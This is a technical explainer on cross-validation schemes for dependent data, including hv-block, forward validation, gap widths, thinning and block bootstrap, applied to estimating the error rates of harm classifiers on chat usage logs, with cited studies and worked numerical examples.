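### hv-block cross-validation

Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, extended the single test record to a block of $2v+1$ records:

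1. Choose a centre $i$, at least $v$ records from either end of the log.
2. Use records $i-v$ to $i+v$ as the test block.
3. Discard the $h$ records on each side of the block, or as many as exist if the block is near an end.
4. Fit the component to the rest and average its loss over the test block.
5. Move the centre one record along and repeat, then average over all the centres.

With $h = 3$ and $v = 2$, four of the 16 splits are:

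```
centre 3     TTTTT...############
centre 4     .TTTTT...###########
centre 10    ####...TTTTT...#####
centre 18    ############...TTTTT
```

There are $n - 2v$ possible centres, so the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CV}_{hv} = \frac{1}{n-2v}\sum_{i=v+1}^{n-v}\;\frac{1}{2v+1}\sum_{j=i-v}^{i+v}\ell_j\big(f_{(-i)}\big)$$

where $f_{(-i)}$ is the component fitted to all records more than $v+h$ places from $i$.

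Setting $v = 0$ gives h-block cross-validation without the correction. Setting $h = 0$ gives a sliding test block with no gap. Setting both to zero gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a component on each record after training it on all the others. Blocked k-fold is not a special case of hv-block cross-validation, because its test blocks don't overlap.

For a log of $n = 1{,}000$ records, hv-block cross-validation with $v = 25$ and $h = 50$ gives $1{,}000 - 50 = 950$ splits, each with 51 test records. An interior split discards 100 records and trains on the remaining $1{,}000 - 51 - 100 = 849$. Near the ends of the log, part of the gap falls outside it, so the training set can have up to 899 records.

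These 950 splits produce 48,450 losses from only 1,000 records. Treating the losses as independent would make the standard error about seven times too small, even if the records were independent. Arlot and Celisse also cite a proof that no variance estimator for k-fold cross-validation is unbiased under all distributions. The block methods for error bars are still useful here, but analysts should first average the losses for each record, then apply the methods to those averages in time order.

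Having to fit the model many times is a practical obstacle. *Fused LASSO as Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2024) uses hv-block cross-validation to choose the strength of a penalty in a regression model, partly because the number of computations grows less with the length of the series than in leave-one-out. The sliding version needs only $2v$ fewer fits, so the example takes 950 instead of 1,000. The reduction is large only when the test block takes up much of the log.

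### Forward validation

Forward validation trains only on the past and tests on a later period, with or without a gap. The analyst picks a starting point, fits the component to everything before it, tests on the next stretch, adds that stretch to the training data, and continues to the end of the log:

```
step 1    ########TTTT........
step 2    ############TTTT....
step 3    ################TTTT
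```

To add a gap of three records, the analyst drops the last three training records from each row. A single step, with one training period and one test period, also counts as forward validation. Some versions train on a moving window of fixed length instead of the whole past.

Forward validation imitates how a developer would use the component, since no monitor can train on next month's traffic, but its early fits have little data. Aue and Burman (2018), in *Estimation of prediction error in time series*, calculated the effect for stationary series. A component's expected error after training on $t$ records is roughly a constant plus $\beta/t$, where $\beta$ depends on the component. If testing starts 30% of the way through the series and the component is refitted after each record, the average of $\beta/t$ is 1.72 times $\beta/n$, the value for a fit to all $n$ records. If testing starts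 halfway, the factor is 1.39.

Suppose a harm classifier has an error rate of $0.05 + 20/t$ after training on $t$ records. After training on all 1,000 records, its error rate is 7.0%. Forward validation would give an estimate of about 8.4% if testing started after the first 30% of records, and about 7.8% if it started halfway through. A later start reduces the bias but leaves fewer test records, so the estimate becomes noisier.

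Aue and Burman avoid this trade-off with a correction. They start with the full fit's loss on its own training data, which is too low, and add an estimate of the shortfall. For this estimate, they fit the model to the first $t$ records and subtract its average training loss from its loss on record $t+1$. The expected difference shrinks like $1/t$, so they multiply it by $t/n$ to scale it to a fit on the full series, then average over $t$. In one simulation, they fitted a model with 12 lags to 100 strongly dependent records. The true prediction error was 1.405 times the noise variance. Forward validation from the 30% point overestimated it by 0.349 on average, and the corrected version by 0.020. The correction assumes a stationary series, so it would not separate the effect of scarce training data from the effect of a change in usage.

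### Choosing a model or estimating its error

Racine enlarged the test block to choose between models. In 1993 the statistician Jun Shao had shown that leave-one-out cross-validation is inconsistent for choosing variables in linear regression. A consistent method picks the smallest correct model with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow. Leave-one-out finds all the variables that matter, but it has a fixed chance of adding useless ones, however much data there is.

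The size of that chance depends on the share of the data used for training. Adding a useless variable to a regression always reduces the squared error on the training data a little. In large samples the reduction in the total squared error, divided by the noise variance, behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. Arlot and Celisse report Shao's later result that cross-validation with $n_t$ training records acts like a penalty of $\lambda = 1 + n/n_t$ per variable on the same scale. The useless variable therefore gets in when the squared normal variable exceeds $\lambda$. For independent records, and averaging over all possible splits of a given size, this gives:

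| Training records out of 1,000 | Penalty $\lambda$ | Chance of adding one useless variable |
|---|---|---|
| 999 (leave-one-out) | 2.0 | 16% |
| 849 | 2.2 | 14% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 8% |
| 100 | 11.0 | 0.1% |

A log ten times as long would give the same chances if the training shares stayed the same. For the chance to go to zero, $n/n_t$ has to grow without limit. Shao's condition is therefore that the training set keeps growing while its share of the data goes to zero, which leaves nearly all the data for testing.

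Racine argued that h-block cross-validation has the same defect, since it tests one record at a time, and proposed hv-block as a consistent method for stationary series. It is consistent only if $v$ grows so fast that the test block outgrows the training set. In the example, the test block has only 51 records and the training set has 849. With $h = 50$, reducing the training set to 99 records would take $v = 400$ and a test block of 801 records, and even then only for blocks away from the ends of the series.

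Such a split gives a poor estimate of the error of a component that the developer will train on nearly the whole log. Arlot and Celisse point out that if the test and training data are independent, the expected value of a cross-validation estimate depends only on the size of the training set. The estimate is therefore right on average for a component trained on $n_t$ records. The invented classifier has a true error rate of 7.0% after full training, but splits with 849 training records give 7.4% and splits with 99 give about 25%.

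Small training sets can also lead a developer to choose the worse classifier. Suppose a simpler classifier has an error rate of 8% plus $5/t$. It easily beats the first classifier with 99 training records, where its error rate is 13%, but loses with 1,000, where its error rate is 8.5%. A developer who wants the better monitor for deployment should compare the two at close to the full training size. Shao's condition is instead meant for identifying which variables belong in a true model.

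Many comparisons don't need the condition. Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*, studied a version in which the winner is the procedure that does better on a majority of splits. This version picks the better procedure with probability approaching 1 if the ratio of training to test data is suitable, which depends on how fast the procedures converge. If both converge at the fast rate typical of models with a fixed number of parameters, the test set must be much larger than the training set. If at least one converges more slowly, as flexible methods often do, ordinary splits with more than half the data in training can be enough. These results assume independent records, so they are only a guide for usage logs.

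The cross-validation method that estimates error best may not choose the best model, even at ordinary training sizes. Arlot and Celisse cite simulations in which leave-one-out gave the best error estimates but 10-fold cross-validation chose better models. The choice between two models depends only on the sign of the difference between their estimates, so a bias that affects both equally doesn't change it.

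How an analyst scores a test block can also matter. Cooper and colleagues used simulated series to compare two forecasting models, one of which lacked a useful predictor. They scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the test data, either record by record or jointly for the whole block. With independent records, both methods worked about equally well. At the strongest dependence, record-by-record scoring usually ranked the worse model higher, while joint scoring was little affected. Joint scoring needs a test block of several records, which hv-block provides and h-block does not. The component being tested must also give a joint probability for the whole block. A forecast of daily violation rates could do this, but most harm classifiers cannot.

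Using the same splits to choose a classifier and to estimate its error creates another bias. Suppose ten classifiers all have a true error rate of 7%, and their estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 5.5% on average. A developer who picks that classifier and reports its score will understate its error by about 1.5 points on average. A gap between the training and test blocks doesn't remove this bias, because the selection causes it. Arlot and Celisse describe a remedy that treats the selection as part of the fitting. Within each training set, the analyst runs a separate cross-validation to choose a classifier, then tests it on the outer test block.

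### The missing consistency proof

*hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* reports a mistake in Racine's argument for consistency. Shao had proved consistency for several schemes, including one whose test sets form a balanced incomplete block design (BIBD). In a BIBD, each record appears in as many test sets as any other record, and each pair of records appears together in as many test sets as any other pair. For seven records, the test sets {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {5,6,1}, {6,7,2} and {7,1,3} form a BIBD because each record appears three times and each pair once.

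Hv-block cross-validation lacks this balance, although Racine assumed it had it. In the example with $v = 25$, two neighbouring records in the middle of the log share 50 test blocks, while two records more than 50 places apart never share one. No choice of $v$ would fix this. The first and last records can share a contiguous test block only if it covers the whole log, which would leave nothing to train on. A balanced design therefore couldn't let any pair share a block, so every block would have to be a single record.

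The error invalidates the argument that hv-block cross-validation is consistent, but it does not prove that the method is inconsistent. The question is open according to the 2019 note, and no later proof appears to have settled it.

The closest result is in Lusompa's *Regression Model Selection Under General Conditions* (2025), which shows that leave-one-out and h-block cross-validation are asymptotically optimal for a wide range of regression models and dependent data. Asymptotically optimal means that the loss of the chosen model, divided by the loss of the best model on the list, converges to 1. Lusompa believes nobody had shown this for h-block before, though Arlot and Celisse list earlier optimality results for the uncorrected version in narrower problems, such as choosing how much to smooth a density estimate. The theorem also covers k-fold cross-validation with small folds, and the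 paper proves optimality for forward validation as well.

The theorem does not complete Racine's argument. It requires the discarded share of the data to go to zero, whereas Racine's regime requires the training share to go to zero. It also assumes that at most one candidate model is correct, but Shao's problem arises when several are, because adding a useless variable to a correct model leaves it correct.

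Lusompa doubts that consistency is worth pursuing, and calls it "a distinction without a difference". If the true model is not among the candidates, no method can select it. Even when it is, a consistent method may do worse in a finite sample. He cites a simulation in which AIC, which is not consistent, found the true model more often than two consistent selection rules did. No one has proved that hv-block cross-validation will find the right model in a long enough log. That matters little to a developer who wants to know how often a harm classifier fails, since an error estimate doesn't depend on consistent selection.

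### Why the newest records count least

The same imbalance gives the newest records little weight in the error estimate. A record in the middle of the log falls in $2v+1$ test blocks, but the last record falls in only one. In the example with $n = 1{,}000$ and $v = 25$, the analyst tests each interior record 51 times, the second-newest record twice and the newest once. The oldest records get equally little weight, but the newest ones usually matter more for a deployed system.

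The newest 50 records are 5% of the log but get only 2.6% of the weight in the hv-block estimate, and the newest ten are 1% of the log but get only 0.11%. Suppose a new jailbreak started to circulate 50 records ago, and a classifier that is wrong on 5% of older records is wrong on 40% of these. Its error rate over the whole log is 6.75%, but the hv-block estimate would be about 5.9%. If the jailbreak had started only ten records ago, it would barely affect the estimate.

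Larger test blocks extend the problem to older records. With $v = 400$, the newest 100 records make up a tenth of the log but get only 3.2% of the weight.

One remedy is to reweight the losses. The analyst first averages all the losses for each record, and then averages over records:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{c_j}\sum_{i\,:\,|i-j|\le v}\ell_j\big(f_{(-i)}\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over the permitted centres and $c_j$ is the number of test blocks that contain record $j$. Every record then has a weight of $1/n$, and the analyst needs no additional fits. The newest record's loss comes from a single fit, but this matters little when the fits share most of their training data. Reweighting does not help with pairs of records that never share a block, so the consistency argument still fails.

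The other remedy is to keep the gap but use test blocks that don't overlap. With 20 blocks of 50 records and $h = 50$, the analyst tests every record exactly once and trains on 850 records in an interior split. The training set is almost the same size as in the sliding version, but the analyst needs only 20 fits instead of 950. This seems the better default for estimating the error of a classifier that takes a lot of compute to train.

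The method's result depends somewhat on where the cuts fall, so *Beyond average warming* repeats the procedure with shifted cuts. With blocks of 50 records and five repetitions, the cuts would move by ten records each time, for a total of 100 fits. Each record would be in five test sets, so all records would keep equal weight. Because the shifts are cyclic, in four of the five repetitions one test set joins the newest records to the oldest. That set needs a gap at both of its inner edges, and an analyst who wants to know how the component does on recent traffic should report the two parts separately.

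Both remedies weight all records equally, from the first day of the log to yesterday. This is appropriate if the log is stationary. If usage is changing, it may be better to give the newest records more weight, which forward validation does by never testing on the oldest ones.

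## How wide should the gap and the blocks be, and does thinning help?

In hv-block cross-validation, the analyst must choose the gap $h$ and the size of the test block. A gap that is too narrow allows leakage, while one that is too wide discards training data needlessly. The right width depends on how fast dependence fades, and the analyst can use a result from probability theory to convert the mixing coefficients into a width in hours.

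### Why a gap works

The coefficient $\beta(h)$ measures how much the past up to a moment $t$ helps to predict anything that happens from $t+h$ onwards:

$$\beta(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_B \big|P(B \mid \text{past up to } t) - P(B)\big|\Big]$$

$B$ is any event from $t+h$ onwards. For each possible past, the formula takes the largest change in the probability of such an event, then averages over pasts. The coefficient is 0 for independent records and never exceeds 1.

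Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, coupled dependent data with independent blocks, so that classical theory applies to the blocks. Take $\mu$ stretches of a stationary log with gaps of at least $h$ between them, and write $S$ for these stretches. Let $S'$ be imaginary stretches with the same individual distributions, but independent of one another. For any quantity $g$ that lies between 0 and $M$,

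$$\big|\mathbb{E}\,g(S) - \mathbb{E}\,g(S')\big| \le (\mu-1)\,M\,\beta(h)$$

Suppose we replace the stretches with independent copies one at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most $\beta(h)$, so it changes the expected value of $g$ by at most $M\beta(h)$. After $\mu-1$ replacements, all the stretches are independent.

Forward validation with a gap has two stretches, the training period and the test period. Let $g$ be the test-period error rate of a classifier fitted to the training period, so that $M = 1$. On average, this error rate differs by at most $\beta(h)$ from the classifier's error rate on independent data.

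In an invented log where $\beta(h) = e^{-h/12}$, with $h$ in hours, keeping the difference below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes a gap of $12\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ hours. That is about 83 hours for a tolerance of 0.001 and about 138 for 0.00001. Rare events need the wider gap because the tolerance has to be small relative to their rate. If a monitor misses violations on 100 of every 100,000 turns, a tolerance of 0.001 is as large as the rate itself, while 0.00001 is 1% of it.

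A test block in the middle of the log has a gap on each side, which splits the log into three stretches. This doubles the bound, so each gap must be about 8 hours longer. Treating 20 test blocks as independent, for example to put an error bar on their average, multiplies the bound by 19. At a tolerance of 0.001, each gap between those blocks would have to be 118 hours long, and the gaps alone would take up more than 93 days.

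These widths are for the worst case, since the bound covers every possible $g$, and the actual error can be far smaller. Suppose the autocorrelation between unsafe turns 83 hours apart is 0.001, and 0.1% of turns are unsafe. The chance that two turns 83 hours apart are both unsafe is then 0.000002, compared with 0.000001 under independence. The difference is a thousand times smaller than the bound.

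Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, give another sign of how cautious the theory is. They simulated 200,000 records, each equal to half the previous one plus a random shock. For their guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, they had to use records at least 17 steps apart, which left 11,764. By the formula for first-order autocorrelation, the average of all 200,000 records is as precise as an average of about 66,700 independent ones. Spacing the records more widely than necessary made the guarantee worse. When they used blocks instead of single records, the upper bound on the model's error rose from 4.68 with blocks of 21 to 6.09 with blocks of 40.

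The mixing coefficients of a real log are unknown, and Metakalard and colleagues describe estimating them as complex. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011) offers a method based on histograms, which suits a series of numbers better than a log of conversations. Returning users with lasting habits may also keep $\beta(h)$ above the tolerance for every $h$, in which case no gap would be wide enough.

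### Rules of thumb for the gap

Without the coefficients, analysts set the gap based on the length of the log or the size of the test block. Burman, Chow and Nolan's rule keeps $h/n$ fixed. Analysts can instead let the gap grow more slowly than the log, so that $h/n$ goes to zero. Arlot and Celisse cite a 1990 proof by Hart and Vieu that, under short-range dependence, cross-validation with a gap that grows "not too fast" is asymptotically optimal for choosing how much to smooth a density estimate.

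The two rules give very different gaps in a long log. If $h/n$ is fixed at 0.1, the gap on each side is 67 hours in a 28-day log and 28 days in a 280-day log. But keeping more data doesn't make dependence last longer. If dependence fades as in the invented log, making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only 28 hours to the gap. A shrinking share is therefore the better rule when dependence is known to be short. A fixed share gives some protection when nobody knows how long dependence lasts, but it discards the same fraction of every log.

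Another rule makes the gap as wide as the test block. *Estimation of Large Covariance and Precision Matrices from Temporally Dependent Observations* (2014) proposes cutting the series into equal blocks, testing on one and dropping its neighbours on both sides. With ten blocks, this leaves seven for training unless the test block is at either end of the series. If this gives too few splits, the analyst adds test blocks at random positions, with gaps of the same width. The method did well in simulations, but the paper describes its theoretical justification as open. *On tail-robust autocovariance matrix estimation for high-dimensional and potentially nonstationary time series* (2026) adapts the method to choose a tuning parameter.

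### What a wide gap costs

Widening the gap trades leakage for the pessimistic bias of a smaller training set. Take a 28-day log with 1,000 graded records, test blocks of two days, and the earlier invented classifier, whose error rate is $0.05 + 20/t$, or 7.0% after full training. Suppose also that leakage lowers the estimate by 3 percentage points when there is no gap, and that this effect shrinks in proportion to $e^{-h/12}$. For an interior test block, the expected results are:

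| Gap on each side | Training records | Error rate without leakage | Estimate with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 929 | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| 24 hours | 857 | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| 83 hours | 682 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 138 hours | 518 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The 24-hour gap gives the estimate closest to the true value, but only because the two biases happen to cancel. A developer can't deliberately choose the gap at which they cancel without knowing the size of the leakage.

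Separating the biases is easier. The developer can train on 518 records at every gap, dropping those farthest from the test block when there are more. In a stationary log, any change in the estimate then comes from leakage. In the example, the estimates would be 5.9%, 8.5%, 8.9% and 8.9%, so they stop rising between 24 and 83 hours. The developer would choose a gap in that range and use Burman's correction for the missing training data. With real data, noise will make it harder to see where the curve flattens. Leakage from users whose habits outlast every gap tried could also remain after the curve flattens.

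Longer test blocks require fewer fits but leave less data for training. With an 83-hour gap, one-day blocks need 28 fits, and each interior fit trains on about 20 days of data. Seven-day blocks need four fits, but the interior ones train on 14 days. In simulations by Cooper and colleagues, widening either the gap or the test block at first made cross-validation less likely to choose the wrong model, but widening it further made that error more likely as training data ran short. The size of the test block mattered more than the size of the gap.

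### What happens when the gap is too narrow

Even weakly correlated noise can make ordinary cross-validation fail badly at choosing how much to smooth a series. Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, studied records that follow a smooth curve plus correlated noise. A kernel estimator recovers the curve by taking a weighted average of the records within a window around each point. A narrow window gives a jagged curve, and a wide one can flatten real changes. A developer would have to choose the window's width when looking for a trend in daily violation rates.

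Hart proved that when the noise has strong enough positive correlation, leave-one-out cross-validation chooses a window so narrow that the fitted curve passes almost through every record. As in Lusompa's example, the neighbours of a held-out record share part of its noise. This lowers the cross-validation error most for narrow windows, because they give the neighbours the most weight.

The result holds even when correlation is fairly weak. With first-order autocorrelation and a common choice of weights, the correlation between neighbouring records only has to exceed 0.164. If records two or more places apart are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.25 between neighbours is enough. Discarding one record on each side of the test record would then remove the problem, because the noise in the remaining records would be uncorrelated with the noise in the test record.

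More data makes the problem worse. Hart's simulations used a related criterion that also assumes uncorrelated noise. With a correlation of 0.35 and low noise, it gave a window half the best width for 100 records and a quarter of the best width for 300. On European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869, the same criterion gave a window parameter of 2.1 years. Allowing for correlation gave 24 or 37 years, depending on the model of the noise.

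*Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors* (Chu and Marron, 1991) compares two remedies. Leave-$(2l+1)$-out cross-validation is h-block without the correction, with a gap of $l$ records on each side. Partitioned cross-validation uses thinning (keeping only some of the records). It splits the series into $g$ thinner ones, each containing every $g$-th record, runs ordinary cross-validation on each, and combines the chosen windows. This uses all the records but never puts neighbours in the same run.

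Hall, Lahiri and Polzehl (1995) report in *On Bandwidth Choice in Nonparametric Regression* that, with short-range dependence, leaving out neighbours can lead to the best window in large samples if $l$ grows at a suitable rate, while partitioning was relatively unsuccessful. Partitioning probably did worse because the thinned series look almost uncorrelated, but the analyst applies the chosen window to the full series, which is correlated. According to Hart's formula, the best window for noise with a first-order autocorrelation of 0.5 is $3^{1/5} \approx 1.25$ times as wide as for uncorrelated noise with the same variance. A method that uses only widely spaced records cannot find this factor.

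Leaving out neighbours can fail when correlation fades slowly. Hall and colleagues proved that it works in large samples even under long-range dependence. They proved the same for a block bootstrap, which adds resampled blocks of residuals to a preliminary curve and smooths the result again. In simulations with 1,600 records, cross-validation worked well with $l$ at 40 or 60 when correlation fell by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 5 records. When correlation took 40 records to fall that far, cross-validation selected the narrowest permitted window almost every time, and no plausible $l$ helped. The block bootstrap gave good results with any block length from 40 to 100.

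Even at $l = 100$, the widest gap shown, the nearest training records had a correlation of about 0.08 with the test record. In a usage log with returning users, records could similarly stay correlated across gaps of months. The experiment concerned smoothing, though, so it doesn't show that a block bootstrap can replace a test of a harm classifier.

### Choosing block lengths from the data

The blocks of a block bootstrap serve a different purpose from test blocks, as they have to be long enough to contain most of the dependence. Stashevsky's software includes a rule for their length that Politis and White published in 2004 and corrected with Patton in 2009. The analyst estimates the autocorrelations, finds the distance beyond which they are indistinguishable from zero, and uses the ones up to that distance to compute

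$$b = \left[\frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_k |k|\,\rho(k)}{\sum_k \rho(k)}\right)^2 n\right]^{1/3}$$

where $k$ runs over negative and positive distances. This is the version for overlapping blocks of fixed length. The correction concerned a variant with blocks of random length.

With first-order autocorrelation $r$, the fraction in the inner brackets is $2r/(1-r^2)$. If successive daily violation rates have a correlation of 0.5, the rule gives blocks of about 4 days for a 28-day log and 10 days for a year. Block length grows with the cube root of the log's length, so a longer log has many more blocks as well as longer ones.

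Nobody appears to have published a test of this rule on rare yes-or-no events, and simple calculations suggest that it would often fail. In the invented log of 5,000 users with 20 turns each, the correlation between neighbouring turns is about 0.00006, while the random noise in an autocorrelation estimated from 100,000 records is about 0.003, or 50 times larger. Applying the rule would therefore most likely show no dependence and lead to blocks of a single turn, which give the binomial error bar again.

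Daily rates are a better input, but 28 of them are too few. Their autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.19, so a true value of 0.3 would often be indistinguishable from zero. Small daily samples make the dependence even harder to detect. If the developer in the earlier 28-day example of daily shocks grades only 1,000 turns a day, most of the variation between measured daily rates is chance, and a true autocorrelation of 0.5 appears as 0.1. If the log has no violations, every daily rate is zero and the autocorrelation is undefined.

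The software also includes a 1995 method by Hall, Horowitz and Jing, which tests candidate block lengths on shorter stretches of the series. But many short stretches of a safety log would contain no violations. For rare events, it seems safer to start with blocks of whole weeks, try two or three longer lengths, and report the widest error bars.

### Regular and random thinning

When neighbouring records repeat one another, thinning makes the remaining records less alike on average, but it adds no information. Regular thinning keeps every $g$-th record, and random thinning keeps each record with a fixed probability $q$. The table shows the effect of thinning on a series of 100,000 records with first-order autocorrelation of 0.9.

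| Records kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 5,260 |
| Every 10th | 4,830 |
| A random tenth | 3,570 |
| Every 50th | 1,980 |
| A random fiftieth | 1,470 |

Keeping every 10th record discards 90% of the data but reduces the effective sample size by only 8%. Keeping every 50th record makes the usual standard error almost correct, because the 2,000 remaining records contain as much information as 1,980 independent ones. But this standard error is 1.6 times as large as the one a block method could get from the full series.

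Random thinning does worse because some of the records it keeps are still next to each other. At $q = 0.1$, one in ten kept records is followed by its original neighbour. Yu's argument therefore helps little, because the bound depends on the smallest gap between records. Regular thinning guarantees a minimum gap, and Metakalard and colleagues prove a version of the inequality for regularly spaced records. With a spacing of 21, their bound on the model's error was 1.77, compared with 4.68 for blocks of the same length. The bound is smaller because the proof can use the variance of single losses, which doesn't mean that the thinned series contains more evidence than the full one.

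Regular thinning can give an unrepresentative sample when usage follows a cycle. A developer who keeps one record every 24 hours sees only one time of day, and one who keeps every seventh day may see only Mondays. Random thinning avoids this. A compromise is to divide the log into short intervals and pick one record at random from each.

In a log with many users, keeping every tenth record also does little to space out each person's turns, because different people's turns interleave. It works much like random thinning within each user. In the earlier log of 5,000 users, where two turns from the same user have a correlation of 0.3, keeping a random tenth leaves an average of two turns per user and lowers the design effect from 6.7 to 1.57. The effective sample size still falls, from about 14,900 to 6,400. Choosing exactly two turns from each user gives about 7,700 for the same amount of grading,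 because the turns are spread evenly across users. If users differ in how much they send, the analyst has to weight each user's turns by that user's traffic, or the result will be an average over users instead of turns.

Thinning also reduces leakage, but not reliably. If a held-out prompt has three near-copies in the log, random five-fold cross-validation has an over 99% chance of training on at least one of them. Keeping only a random tenth of the records lowers that chance to 22%. But a random tenth of WildChat would still contain about 390 copies of its most frequent jailbreak prompt. A more direct fix is to group near-copies and keep each group on one side of the split.

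### Common shocks and the cost of grading

Thinning within days does nothing about common shocks, because every remaining turn still shares its day with all the others. In the 28-day example, keeping a tenth of the turns leaves 10,000 a day. The variance of the violation rate becomes

$$\frac{0.0005^2}{28} + \frac{0.001 \times 0.999}{28 \times 10{,}000}$$

The day-level standard error stays at about 0.000094. The variance from sampling turns is ten times what it was before, so the total standard error rises from about 0.000096 to 0.000112.

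Thinning lowers the design effect from 26 to 3.5, but the binomial formula's standard error, 0.000060, is still only about half the true value. The thinned log therefore needs clustering by day or a block method as much as the full log did.

Thinning helps when grading is expensive. In this example, the developer grades 280,000 turns instead of 2.8 million, and the standard error rises by only 16%. Grading only 1,000 turns a day would more than double the original standard error, to 0.000211, because sampling noise would then exceed the differences between days.

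The standard error depends on which turns the developer drops. Grading half the turns on every day gives a standard error of 0.000098. Grading all the turns on half the days takes the same amount of grading and gives 0.000136, if the days are independent.

By the same logic, a developer with a fixed grading budget should spread it over as long a period as possible. Grading 1,000 turns a day for 280 days gives a standard error of 0.000067, which is lower than the standard error from grading every turn for 28 days and takes a tenth of the work. This assumes that the long-run rate stays the same for all 280 days, so the calculation fails if the developer changes the model or the system prompt in that time.

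When violations are very rare, thinning can greatly raise the upper bound on their rate. By the rule of three, 100,000 independent safe turns give an upper bound of 3 violations per 100,000, and keeping only a tenth of those turns raises it to 30 per 100,000. A developer who can't afford to grade every turn could run a cheap classifier over the whole log, grade every turn it flags and a random sample of the rest, and weight each sampled turn by the inverse of its chance of selection. This keeps most of the violations that the classifier can detect. A violation it misses still has only a small chance of being sampled, and counts for many turns if it is, so the error bar can remain wide.

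## Do blocked methods give more accurate estimates in practice?

Researchers can test a splitting scheme by setting aside the end of a data series. They use the scheme on the earlier part to estimate a model's error, fit the model to all of that part, and measure its actual error on the end. Better schemes give estimates closer to the actual error. Most of these tests involve forecasts of single numerical series, such as temperatures or prices, though one large study used tweets.

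### Forecasts of a single series

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six procedures on synthetic and real series. Some used cross-validation, including blocked folds and a version that removes dependent training records, and others tested only on the last part of the series. Ignoring dependence did no practical harm, and cross-validation led to more robust choices between models than testing only on the last part. They still recommended blocked folds as the standard because these use all the data and avoid the theoretical problem of dependence.

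Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, objected that this kind of comparison favours cross-validation, because it averages over several folds while the last part of a series provides only one test. They also noted that most of the series in earlier work were artificial and stationary. They compared 11 schemes on 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology. They used each scheme to estimate a model's root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of a forecast's mistakes, from the first 70% of a series, and then measured the model's actual RMSE on the remaining 30%. They ranked the schemes by the absolute difference between the two.

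A statistical test classified 97 of the series as stationary. On these, blocked cross-validation had the best average rank, hv-block cross-validation also did well, and random folds were among the worst. On the 77 non-stationary series, the best scheme was a form of forward validation that picks ten random points, trains on a stretch before each point and tests on a shorter stretch after it. Blocked methods came next and random folds came last.

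These rankings are averages, and the best scheme varied widely from one series to another. The rankings also depend on which series are included. In a preprint of the same study, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) used 62 real series, and random folds ranked first on the 31 stationary ones.

The study gives little support for adding a gap. In simulations with three kinds of stationary series, hv-block cross-validation ranked first for one kind, and versions of forward validation ranked first for the other two. On the real stationary series, plain blocked folds did slightly better than hv-block. One possible reason is that the models predicted each value from the values just before it and may already have accounted for most of the dependence. A gap would then remove training data without preventing much leakage.

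### When random folds are good enough

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value only from earlier values of the same series:

$$y_t = g(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$$

To fit such a model, the analyst turns the series into a table in which row $t$ has the $p$ previous values as inputs and $y_t$ as the target. Neighbouring rows overlap, but the test can legitimately use the previous values because the model will also have them when it makes real forecasts. Random folds cause leakage only if neighbouring rows reveal something about the error $\varepsilon_t$, the part of $y_t$ that the inputs cannot predict. The result therefore requires uncorrelated errors.

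Suppose each value is half the previous one plus an independent shock. A model that uses the previous value leaves only the shocks as errors, which are uncorrelated. A model that always predicts the average leaves errors with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, so it fails the condition that errors be uncorrelated. Bergmeir and colleagues argue that flexible machine-learning models often meet this condition because they include a more suitable model as a special case. In their simulations, k-fold cross-validation did better than testing on the last part of the series or removing dependent records.

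R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) gives the simpler rule that cross-validation works for any model whose predictors are earlier values of the series. This omits the requirement about errors, which a model that uses too few past values can violate.

Lusompa disputes the result for short series. The bias that a gap is meant to reduce remains even if the shocks are uncorrelated, because each target is also an input in the next row. It would be absent only if the inputs were unrelated to past, present and future errors, which is impossible when the inputs are past values of the series. Lusompa says that Bergmeir and colleagues assume this bias is zero and analyse a different effect of correlated errors.

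A harm classifier rarely meets the conditions, because its mistakes on user-written text are correlated. If it misclassifies a popular jailbreak prompt, it will make the same mistake on every copy. One user's unusual vocabulary can also cause mistakes on all of that user's turns.

A forecast of tomorrow's violation rate from previous days' rates is a better candidate. The developer can check whether its errors are correlated from one day to the next, although a few weeks of data would reveal only strong correlation.

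### A test on tweets

The study whose data most closely resembles a chat log is *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues, 2018). Native speakers labelled about 1.4 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers built 138 training sets of different lengths and trained a classifier on each. They estimated each classifier's performance with six schemes, then measured its actual performance on the next 10,000 tweets, or on all the remaining tweets if there were fewer.

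They measured performance mainly by Krippendorff's Alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The classifiers' actual scores ranged from about 0.08 to 0.55. The table shows the median difference between the estimated and actual scores for four of the schemes. Positive numbers mean the estimate was too optimistic.

| Scheme | All languages | Albanian | Portuguese |
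|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | +0.046 | +0.206 | −0.015 |
| Blocked folds, with similar shares of each label | +0.009 | +0.052 | −0.048 |
| Forward validation, nine parts training to one part testing | −0.020 | +0.001 | −0.040 |
| Forward validation, two parts training to one part testing | −0.031 | +0.001 | −0.085 |

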